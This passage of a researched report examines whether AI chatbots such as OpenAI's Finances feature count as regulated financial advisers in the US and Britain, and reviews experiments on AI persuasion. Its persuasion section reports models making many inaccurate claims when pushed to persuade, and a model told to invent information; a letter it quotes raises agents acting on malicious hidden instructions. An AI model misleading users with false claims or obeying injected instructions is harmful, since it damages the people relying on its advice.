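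The guidance treats a company as being in the business if, among other things, it gives specific investment advice on more than rare occasions. The Act excuses incidental advice only for brokers and certain professions, such as lawyers, accountants and teachers. This exception does not cover software companies, so OpenAI could not use it by arguing that investment advice is a small part of its general-purpose software business.

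Compensation means any economic benefit, and the client need not pay a separate fee for the advice, so a $100 subscription that includes the feature probably qualifies. The free plan carries advertising, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT can read your bank statements now*, but it is unclear whether advertising revenue would count as compensation for investment advice.

### The exclusion for publishers

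Even a company that meets all these tests is not an adviser if it publishes a genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exclusion is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Lowe v. SEC*. The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after his criminal convictions, but he kept selling newsletters that recommended stocks. The Court ruled that he could continue because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice, contained no paid promotion that the Court knew of, and were meant to come out on a regular schedule.

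If somebody asks ChatGPT what an index fund is, the answer resembles a newsletter article, because anyone else would get much the same text. An answer based on one user's balances, debts and goals is hard to call impersonal, and OpenAI advertises the guidance as "more personal and complete". The answer also arrives on request, while a newsletter comes out on a schedule.

The First Amendment may give OpenAI a better argument. Three justices in *Lowe* thought the Act did cover the newsletters, but that banning them violated freedom of speech. They would still have let the government license a person who handles a client's affairs and exercises judgement on the client's behalf. Finances looks closer to that kind of service than a newsletter does. But the user makes every final decision, and courts have not settled whether a language model's reply is the company's professional judgement or the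 output of a tool.

Legal status depends on what a company does, so OpenAI's disclaimers do not settle the question. The Act also voids any contract term in which a client waives its protections. Even licensed firms can face enforcement action over such wording. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) includes a settlement with an adviser involving misleading "hedge clauses", terms that purport to limit the adviser's liability.

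Together, these tests suggest that Finances acts as an investment adviser when a paying user asks which funds to hold and gets a specific answer. The case is weaker for free users and general questions, and weaker still for budgeting.

### What an adviser would owe the user

An investment adviser is a fiduciary. The duty of care requires the adviser to make a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances and goals, give advice in the client's best interest, and keep monitoring when the relationship requires it. A careful adviser who could see James's card balance but not the interest rate, as ChatGPT might, would ask for the rate before suggesting an investment.

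Under the duty of loyalty, the adviser must disclose any conflict of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent. OpenAI plans to let users apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT, through the financial software company Intuit. If OpenAI were a fiduciary and earned more from one recommended product than from another, it would at least have to tell the user.

In 1979, the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid, but not to get damages when an adviser breaches its duties. A user who lost money may have other claims under state law, but protection under the Act depends mostly on whether the SEC enforces it.

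### When the rules for brokers apply

Brokers, who carry out trades for others, are subject to a separate standard called Regulation Best Interest. Since June 2020, it has required them to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a securities trade or investment strategy. They must use reasonable care, disclose the key facts and deal with their conflicts of interest. Unlike advisers, they generally have no duty to monitor the account afterwards.

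ChatGPT's Finances feature cannot trade, so OpenAI does not look like a broker. ChatGPT also supports other companies' plugins that can trade, but OpenAI describes those transactions as separate from Finances. That separation would be harder to defend if OpenAI took a commission on each trade.

Robinhood is a broker, but the regulation applies only if it makes a recommendation. When a customer's own agent picks a stock, Robinhood can argue that it only carried out an order. To decide whether a communication is a recommendation, the SEC looks at its content and context, including how closely it is tailored to the customer and whether a reasonable person would take it as a suggestion to act. If Robinhood supplies an agent that reviews the customer's portfolio and then proposes a trade, that proposal looks much more like a recommendation.

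The customer could therefore end up with neither protection. Robinhood could say it made no recommendation, and the model's developer could say it sold software, not advice.

### How the duties work on licensed robo-advisers

A company registered as an adviser has these duties even when its advice is automated. A robo-adviser is a licensed online service that applies fixed rules to a client's questionnaire answers to build and manage a portfolio. The SEC has punished two well-known firms for hiding the reason their robo-advisers held so much cash.

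From March 2015 to November 2018, Charles Schwab's robo-adviser kept between 6% and 29.4% of clients' assets in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. It moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, holding the cash would earn clients less for the same risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients.

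A hypothetical account of $10,000 shows how cash can work as a fee. Suppose $3,000 of it is in cash that pays 1%, while the securities in the rest of the account return 6%:

$3,000 × (0.06 − 0.01) = $150 a year

That is 1.5% of the whole account, more than the 1% a human adviser typically charges. In a year when the securities fell, the cash would help the client instead.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc*, announced on March 23, 2026, concerned a very similar product. Ally had put 30% of each "Cash-Enhanced" account into cash since September 2019, and for three years it recommended this account by default to people opening a robo-adviser account. An outside broker deposited the cash at various banks, including Ally's own, and paid part of the interest to Ally's affiliated broker. Ally told clients the cash was a buffer against risk, but not that it had chosen 30% partly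 to replace the advisory fees it had given up. Its filings also said it managed portfolios by Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method of balancing risk and return, but it used the theory only for the other 70%.

Ally paid a $500,000 penalty. The SEC did not have to prove that Ally meant to deceive anyone, because the section of the Act it used requires only negligence. Neither Schwab nor Ally admitted or denied the findings.

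Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* identifies the Ally case as the first against a robo-adviser under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. The settlement was mild. The penalty went to the government, and clients received a copy of the order but no compensation. The order also did not require Ally to hold less cash. Ally had corrected the main problem in August 2025 by adding a disclosure to a regulatory filing, but the novice investors it was trying to attract are among the people least likely to read such filings.

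The SEC had a specific number to investigate in both cases, but a language model has no line of code that sets the cash share at 30%. If its training or instructions favoured a partner's products, the bias might show up only as a slight skew across thousands of conversations.

### The proposal the SEC withdrew

In July 2023, under its previous chairman, Gary Gensler, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to check any technology they used to guide investors' behaviour, and to eliminate or neutralise any effect that put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, so Ally could not have solved its problem by improving its filing.

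The industry objected strongly, and two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the proposal. Critics argued that its definition of technology was so broad it could include an ordinary spreadsheet. They also said that the proposal abandoned the long-standing principle that investors can accept a conflict of interest once they know about it, and that compliance costs would discourage firms from offering useful tools.

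The complaint that the rule was too broad was sound, since a firm could hardly review every formula it used. The argument that disclosure is enough is less convincing for products aimed at beginners. Still, some clients might knowingly choose a free account that holds too much cash over one with a fee, and a strict rule could have taken that choice away.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The withdrawal changed little for ChatGPT, because the rule would have applied only to brokers and to advisers that were registered or required to register. It would not have settled whether OpenAI was a broker or such an adviser.

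### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On June 23, 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman and five other House Democrats sent Atkins 13 questions about trading by AI agents. The letter, published by Rep. Foster's office (2026), also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in the 2023 proposal. Several questions go straight to the gaps described above:

- When would an AI agent or its developer have to register as a broker or adviser?
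- Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's own obligations?
- Must the agent, or the company behind it, act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts?
- Has the SEC assessed the risk that agents will trade on false information or on malicious instructions hidden in the text they read?
- Does the SEC have enough legal authority, or does Congress need to act?

The members asked for written answers by July 31. No public reply appears to have followed.

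The SEC leadership's general position is that existing rules are enough because they are technology-neutral. A firm owes its client the same care and loyalty whether the advice comes from a person, a questionnaire or a language model. In October 2026, the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). The Schwab and Ally cases support this view up to a point, since the SEC brought both under a 1940 law. Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly, and the 2023 proposal came almost three years before ChatGPT could read a bank balance.

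Foster and his colleagues answer that AI developers have so far "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework". Their argument is the stronger one when applied to products like Finances, because technology-neutral duties protect a user only if the company giving the advice is subject to them, and nobody has told OpenAI's users whether OpenAI is. The SEC could resolve much of this uncertainty without a new rule by publishing guidance on when a chatbot with access to someone's accounts becomes an adviser.

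Enforcement after the fact is also slow. Ally's undisclosed conflict of interest lasted almost six years. In that time, a popular chatbot could give the same conflicted advice to far more people than Ally's roughly 80,000 clients.

A new rule looks unlikely for now. Peirce left the SEC in October 2026, and Morrison Foerster reports that Atkins and Uyeda are the SEC's only remaining members.

### State laws on licensed professions

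States have acted faster, but mostly on health. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy to the public, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for support tasks such as administrative work. Nevada restricted AI mental health care the same year. California's narrower rule, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence or that a licensed professional is providing the care.

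A financial version of California's rule would probably let OpenAI keep relying on disclaimers, as long as it stated clearly that ChatGPT is not a registered adviser. A disclaimer would not help under a financial version of the Illinois ban, because the service itself would be illegal.

A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, would make a chatbot's owner liable for advice that only a licensed person may give, in several professions including medicine and law. A notice that the user is talking to a machine would not be a defence.

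Most state securities laws define an investment adviser much as the federal Act does. Advisers that manage little or no client money normally register with the states, although those that work through an interactive website can often register with the SEC instead. A state regulator could therefore test OpenAI's position without waiting for the federal government. A broad ban modelled on Illinois's would be less targeted, because it would also take away basic advice about debts and emergency savings from people who have no other adviser.

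## The British financial regulator and advice from unlicensed chatbots

Britain's legal test for financial advice is more specific than that of the United States. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises British financial firms, has also been more open about its view of chatbots. It treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit and does not plan to ask for new legislation. But the legal test depends on what a business does, and some chatbot answers seem to meet it.

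### The shortage of affordable advice

Few people in Britain pay for advice, and many keep their savings in cash. Mills counts about £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. Among adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% hold at least three-quarters of that money in cash. Some have good reasons, such as plans to buy a house next year, but many people with decades until retirement would probably do better with some of their savings in shares.

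Price is a large part of the problem. At the end of 2012, the regulator banned advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investment products they recommend, so advisers have since had to charge clients a fee. The ban removed a serious conflict of interest, but it made the cost of advice much more visible to people with small sums to invest.

Take Helen, a hypothetical 47-year-old with £40,000 in a pension. If full advice took ten hours at £200 an hour, she would pay £2,000, or 5% of the pension. Her money is all in a cash fund, and she wants to know whether to move it. If the cash only keeps up with inflation, she will still have £40,000 in today's money at 67. If a fund of shares grew 3% a year faster than inflation, she would have:

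£40,000 × 1.03²⁰ ≈ £72,000

The advice could earn Helen many times its price, but she would have to pay for it upfront, and shares could return much less than 3%.

### Advice, guidance and targeted support

The regulatory perimeter legally separates activities that need a regulator's authorisation from those that do not. A licensed investment firm's advice falls inside the perimeter when it becomes a personal recommendation, which means that the firm recommends a particular investment to a particular person and either presents it as suitable for them or bases it on their circumstances. Suitability rules then apply. Guidance does not include a personal recommendation, but it can explain what a cash fund is or set out a person's options.

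Targeted support, which firms with the FCA's permission have been able to offer since April 2026, falls between the two. The firm defines a group of customers who share a few characteristics and a likely problem, then prepares one suggestion for all of them. A pension provider, for example, might suggest its diversified fund to all customers under 50 whose whole pension is in cash. The firm must have good grounds to expect that the suggestion will leave the group better off, and must make clear that it has not looked at each person's full circumstances.

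The Consumer Duty also applies to licensed firms, whichever kind of help they give, but not to companies without a licence. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, summarises the Duty as requiring firms to avoid causing harm they could have foreseen, to tell customers what they need to know and to help them work towards their financial goals.

Helen could put her question to any of the three.

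| | Licensed adviser | Firm giving targeted support | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows about Helen | Her whole situation, because the adviser has to ask | Her age, her fund and a few other facts | Whatever she types or has stored |
| What it may tell her | To move to a named fund, with reasons that fit her | A ready-made suggestion for customers like her, possibly a named fund | General information and views on types of investment; recommending a named fund probably needs a licence |
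| Main duties | Suitability and the Consumer Duty | Targeted support rules and the Consumer Duty | Ordinary consumer and contract law |
| If the advice was bad | Free complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service; a compensation scheme if the firm has failed | The same | Complain to the company or go to court |

Neither the Ombudsman nor the compensation scheme would compensate Helen just because the market fell. She would have to show the Ombudsman that the firm treated her badly, and the scheme pays only when a licensed firm cannot. Still, complaining is free, which matters a lot to someone who could not afford to sue.

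Suppose Helen is ill and may have to stop working at 50. An adviser would find this out and probably keep part of her money safe. A targeted support firm might not find out unless it asked customers about early retirement. If she had mentioned her diagnosis to the chatbot last month, it could have more information about her than the licensed pension provider, though the company behind it would have far fewer obligations to her.

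### The Mills Review and its five levels

The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. He drew on 140 written submissions and published his review on July 6, 2026. The review grades AI systems by how much they leave to the human.

| Level | Human's role | What the AI might do with Helen's pension | Risks Mills identifies |
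|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Explain what a cash fund is | Accuracy and misplaced reliance |
| 2 | Collaborator | Compare funds with her | Influence that resembles advice |
| 3 | Consultant | Draw up a plan to switch and ask for her preferences | Over-reliance and weak challenge |
| 4 | Approver | Prepare the switch for her to approve | Badly set permissions and safeguards |
| 5 | Observer | Move the money within limits she set earlier | Consent, accountability and redress |

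The regulatory perimeter comes under strain early because a conversation can go from level 1 to level 3 in a few messages, without a product launch that a regulator would notice. Matthew Gregory, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, told Investment International that the review identifies near-term pressure on the perimeter and operational resilience. The resilience rules require firms to keep important services running through disruptions, which is harder if many firms depend on the same model.

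Licensed firms also have to show that their customers get good results. A firm may need to explain why it treated one customer differently from another, but a language model can give different answers to similar questions, and its answers can change after an update. Mills therefore argues that testing a model once, before launch, is not enough for riskier uses.

The Senior Managers Regime, which holds named executives responsible for parts of a firm, gets harder to apply at levels 4 and 5. An executive may have to answer for a decision made by another company's model, and that model may have changed since the decision. No firm told Mills that the regime should change, but many were working out how to comply with it.

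Redress is hardest at level 5. If Helen set her limits in January and an agent moved her pension in June, a bad result could come from her limits, the agent's choice or the pension provider's decision to accept the instruction, and only the provider is certain to have a licence.

Mills nevertheless finds the overall framework sound, and the firms he consulted mostly wanted clarity about the existing rules. He is less confident about the regulatory perimeter. His first recommendation is a review of general-purpose models within three to six months. According to Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services*, the review should examine how people use these models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) adds that it should test how the rules on advice and financial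 promotions apply to conversations. The FCA would then choose between amending its guidance, recommending that the government change the perimeter, and making no change.

Six months from publication ends on January 6, 2027. The FCA does not appear to have published any findings yet.

In the meantime, according to ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*, the review recommends that the FCA watch for evidence of harm and have intervention tools ready. Debt advice and consumer support organisations have already told Mills about people who got wrong information from general-purpose AI and then needed advisers to steer them back to a safer course. This evidence is anecdotal, with no count of how often this happens or how many people the same tools helped. Mills also notes that false information can keep influencing people after a correction.

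Another of the seven recommendations addresses the shortage of advice by proposing a trusted AI service, run in the public interest, to improve people's financial capability. This could give Helen a free alternative to a commercial chatbot, though its value would depend on whether it could comment on her own pension or only explain pensions in general.

### What people do, and what protection they expect

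The polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 British adults for the review in April 2026. About two-thirds used AI, but far fewer used it for financial tasks. Of the 92% who had done at least one such task, 16% used AI for it (about 15% of all adults), mostly to get information or suggestions. Among those who used AI for finance, 24% had uploaded personal data or documents about themselves.

The survey also described three hypothetical tools, on a simpler scale than the review's five levels. The share who would probably or definitely use each one fell as the tool did more on its own:

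- 36% for AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations
- 30% for AI that also acts, but asks permission each time
- 20% for AI that acts alone on preset instructions or goals

The 20% figure rises to 28% among people who already use AI. Mills sees underlying demand for automation in these answers. The answers are a weak forecast, because people often say they would use a product they later ignore, and the question did not mention a price. The figures could also be too low if people get used to delegating small tasks first.

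The survey asked people about someone who got advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route to redress if the advice went wrong, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The rest were wrong or unsure. One focus group member asked Mills's researchers, "If it does something and it cost me loads of money, am I protected?"

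The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports on a smaller survey the regulator ran on July 24. It covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some in the next year. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Among all respondents, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers.

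In this group of young people interested in investing, 44% mistakenly believed that regulation covers AI-generated financial information. About a third expected the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme to compensate them if AI advice went wrong. These percentages are weak evidence about the whole population, but this group is the most likely to act on an answer about which fund to buy.

### The FCA's response

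The FCA replied on October 19 in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer (Rusu, 2026). Rusu said the FCA was taking six of the seven recommendations into its current work. She asked providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice. She also wanted major incident reporting to cover serious AI failures and near misses.

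Rusu promised that the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents that act on a customer's behalf. The framework would cover how an agent identifies itself, what authority the customer has given it and who is accountable for what it does. EconoTimes notes that the FCA set no deadline for the framework or the disclaimers.

The FCA also published examples of how firms use AI, drawn from its supervision and its testing programmes. Topics include testing results across different customer groups, assigning responsibility and preparing for outages. The examples add no new requirements. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

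The October response to the review was cautious and changed little for chatbots that only talk. Some had read the review as a turning point. In July, *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution* (Salem, 2026) described the review as a move away from a hands-off approach to AI agents.

The FCA took a firmer line on agents in late November, when it told technology companies and social media platforms to assess what their agents actually do. It warned that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for a licence. Albu reports that it also said it would use its powers against unlicensed services if necessary. It now wants operational safeguards as well as disclaimers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that an app could start by presenting information and later gain functions that bring it inside the regulatory perimeter.

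Licensed firms also need to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders. Separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting it act within limits set in advance. On November 30 the FCA again stressed that agents need clear limits, this time with examples of good and poor practice (O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

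### What a disclaimer can achieve

A one-sentence disclaimer could correct the common belief that the Ombudsman will help. Helen might still follow the chatbot, but she would know that she was taking the risk herself, and she might pay for advice on larger decisions.

It is much less likely to help her recognise a bad answer. In the July survey, 73% of respondents already knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check the sources it cites. Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. Since 86% and 38% add up to 124%, at least 24% must have held both of the last two views. Some of them may have meant that they would check the sources and then follow the AI, which is more sensible than following it unchecked. But most of these people would learn nothing new from a general reminder that AI makes mistakes.

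Evidence from fund advertising suggests that the wording of a warning matters a great deal. In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested the standard American warning that past performance does not guarantee future results, and found that it did not make people less willing to invest in the advertised funds. A stronger warning that high returns generally do not persist worked much better. Chatbot users may react differently, but the finding favours a notice that states a specific consequence, such as "If this advice is wrong, you cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service."

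When and where the notice appears probably matters too. Users soon stop noticing a line at the bottom of every chat, and are more likely to notice one that appears only when the chatbot discusses a particular pension or fund. AI companies could test this cheaply by showing different notices to randomly chosen users, then asking them what protection they think they have. The tests should also check whether a notice frightens people out of acting at all. It could put Helen off moving her pension out of cash, and she has no adviser to ask instead.

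As in the United States, a disclaimer does not settle whether the company needs a licence.

### Whether chatbots already give regulated advice

The FCA believes that its existing rules can adapt to AI. It says on its general AI page that it does not plan to introduce extra regulations and will rely on existing frameworks (FCA). In June, its chief executive argued in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that "Legislation will never keep up" with the technology (Rathi, 2026). He pointed out that buy-now-pay-later lending took about six years to come within the FCA's regulatory perimeter, and that the FCA intervened before then. In 2022, for example, it used general consumer law to get four of these lenders to change potentially unfair contract terms.

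That argument works well for licensed firms because the Consumer Duty is about results, so it applies to a bank's chatbot as much as to its call centre. The argument works less well for unlicensed firms. The buy-now-pay-later example shows that the FCA has some tools for dealing with firms outside its regulatory perimeter, but changing a contract term is much easier than improving millions of individual answers.

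A second view is that the law does not need to be stretched, because some chatbots already give regulated advice without a licence, and the FCA should enforce the law. This view has more legal support than the phrase "general-purpose chatbots are not regulated" suggests. Since 2018, licensed firms have for the most part given regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation. Everyone else still faces an older, broader test, which covers advising investors, by way of business, on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice is not personal.

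Compare three answers that a chatbot might give Helen:

1. Over 20 years, cash tends to lose ground to shares, and many people her age hold a mix.
2. With 20 years to go, she should move most of her pension into a diversified fund of shares.
3. She should move it into a particular index fund, which the chatbot names.

The first answer is information. The second is aimed at Helen and could change her retirement, but it probably falls outside the test because it names no particular investment. The third looks like regulated advice if the company gives it by way of business, which would be easier to show if users pay for a subscription. So whether an unlicensed company is giving regulated advice depends more on whether it names a product than on whether it tailors the answer.

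AI companies would have defences even for the third answer. British law has exclusions for some news and information services, and for some overseas advisers whom customers approach on their own initiative. A company could also argue that the user produced the answer by choosing the prompt. Courts have not settled how any of this applies to chatbots.

The FCA has left room for enforcement. When it published the July survey, it said that tools specifically set up to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. OpenAI's Finances feature, which links ChatGPT to bank accounts and offers to review a portfolio, would be hard to present as any other kind of tool if it launched in Britain. The November guidance goes further by focusing on what a product does, whatever its maker calls it.

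Unlicensed advice can also affect licensed firms. In 2021, the Court of Appeal allowed a lorry driver, Russell Adams, to undo his contract with a licensed pension provider because an unlicensed firm in Spain had advised him to enter it. Courts can still uphold such contracts, especially if the provider did not know about the unlicensed advice. But if a court treated a chatbot's recommendation in the same way, pension companies would have good reason to ask new customers whether an unlicensed firm or a chatbot had advised them to sign up.

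Enforcing the rule against naming products would probably do users little harm. Companies could train their models to stop at the second answer, and most of the benefit that Choukhmane and colleagues found came from general advice of that kind, such as holding diversified funds. But cautious companies might block financial questions altogether, which would hurt people without an adviser most.

Enforcement would also not cover the second answer, which can do serious damage because it is bad advice for the Helen who may have to stop work at 50, whether or not it names a fund. Bringing that answer inside the perimeter would probably require a change in the law. The FCA says that Parliament sets the boundary, but it has also said it will not advocate legislative change. Unless the FCA reconsiders, one of the three outcomes Mills proposed for the review of general-purpose models seems to be ruled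 out before the review has reported.

### Whether licensed firms are at a disadvantage

Licensed firms complain that the rules hold them back while their unlicensed competitors can say what they like. The law firm TLT sees competitive tension between regulated firms and AI platforms that fall outside regulation (TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*). Mills warns that whoever controls the AI a customer talks to may also influence which products she sees.

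Helen's pension provider knows her age and her fund. To suggest a switch through targeted support, it needs the regulator's permission, a defined group, evidence that the suggestion suits that group, and a way to handle complaints. If it takes too much account of her personal circumstances, it risks making a personal recommendation and having to meet the full suitability rules. A chatbot can make a personal recommendation using everything she has ever told it, without meeting any of these requirements.

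Legally, though, the unlicensed company is in the weaker position. It faces the broader test, and giving regulated advice without a licence can be a crime. Its advantage comes from giving general answers that name no product and from the lack of enforcement so far. The licensed firm can name a fund, carry out the switch and offer Helen a free route to complain. Customers should value that protection, since 67% of the adults in the April survey were highly concerned about a lack of protection when using AI for finance. But most people do not know that the chatbot lacks it, which makes it hard for licensed firms to compete on protection. Those firms therefore have as much to gain from a clear disclaimer as consumers do.

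Britain has begun to narrow the gap by letting licensed firms do more. Wealth and advice companies broadly welcomed the Mills Review because it identified ways AI could cut the cost of advice (Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026)). Letting licensed firms do more is a better remedy than forbidding chatbots to discuss money, because it gives Helen another affordable option without taking one away. It would work better if the FCA also published sample chatbot answers and marked which of them need a licence. That would fall under the first of Mills's three options, amended guidance, and would not need an Act of Parliament.

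## Experiments on whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive

A chatbot that remembers a user's medical diagnosis can give them better pension advice. Many people worry that it could also talk the user into a bad pension more easily by tailoring its arguments. Researchers have tested this mostly on political opinions, where they can measure how much people's views change without deciding who is right.

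A fair test of tailoring compares an AI system that has a person's details with the same system without them. Comparing tailored AI with a human, or with no argument at all, mixes the effect of tailoring with everything else that makes AI persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a political study in which a chatbot personalised its answers to people's political preferences. In the first three experiments, personalisation looked like the chatbot's most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group that got untailored answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

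### A debate with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans took part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use this information "astutely". Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

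People who debated the tailored GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without their details. The researchers convert this into a more intuitive number:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

When the two opponents were not equally persuasive, the tailored GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64% of the time. This does not mean that 64% of people changed their minds.

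It also doesn't show that tailoring made the difference, because the comparison is with a human. The original paper reported that tailored GPT-4 also beat plain GPT-4, with a P value of 0.04, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in September, and the P value rose to 0.07. The corrected estimate is that tailoring raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. By the same conversion as above, the tailored version would win about 60% of the time, with a plausible range of 49% to 69%.

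The change from 0.04 to 0.07 is small, and the evidence was already weak before the correction. Tailoring may well have helped, but the experiment, with only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, was too small to establish that. Human debaters who could see the same details did no better than those who couldn't, though they had only a few minutes to use them.

### Tailoring compared with other ways to persuade

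Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with 42,357 British adults. Many took part in more than one of the three studies, for a total of 76,977 participations. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

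The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

1. They gave the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it.
2. They trained models on conversations that included those reasons and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
3. They used a second model, trained with the same information, to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts of each reply.

Untailored conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points on average. Tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three tailoring methods added more than one point.

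An average of 0.43 points could mean that one person in 100 moves by 43 points, say from 30 to 73, and the other 99 don't move. If everyone who moved shifted that far, an untailored conversation would move about 20 people in 100, and tailoring would raise that to 21. Across a million conversations, tailoring would move 10,000 more people, which could matter in a close vote. But the untailored conversation has about 20 times the effect that tailoring adds, so it is a much greater reason to worry about persuasive AI.

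The same experiments measured other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with only telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive draft (open models) | 2.32 |
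| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Picking the best draft worked less well on companies' own models than on open models, which anyone can download and modify. On companies' own models it added only 0.63 points, not much more than tailoring did. The largest gain in the table came from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between two releases, apparently without any increase in its size. An ordinary update that users barely notice can therefore change a model's persuasiveness a lot. Persuasiveness also varies between companies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive.

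### More claims and more errors

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Two of the more psychological strategies, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. This may be why a profile adds so little, since knowing that someone is 47 and votes Conservative gives a model few new facts about rail fares or immigration.

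Many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version.

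The researchers then looked at the combinations of model, training, instructions and tailoring that they expected to persuade best. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. The models also made more claims per conversation (22.5, compared with 5.6), and more of those claims were inaccurate (30%, compared with 16%). That works out to roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with one.

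The false claims look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than the reason the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among models given the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. If the errors are a by-product, a developer could reduce them without making its model much less persuasive.

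These results concern what people say they think. For advice, what people do matters more, and the best methods for changing that may be different. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style, and the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second study, presenting information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to act, for example by signing a petition.

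### Why the results differ

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from tailoring at all. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on political topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message customised to the person
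- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people talk themselves round

In most cases, opinions moved by 2.5 to 4 points out of 100. Neither the customised message nor the conversations did clearly better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest. GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments in it, so this result fits the British finding about information.

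The three studies seem to say that tailoring works well, slightly and not at all. Most of that disagreement disappears on closer inspection.

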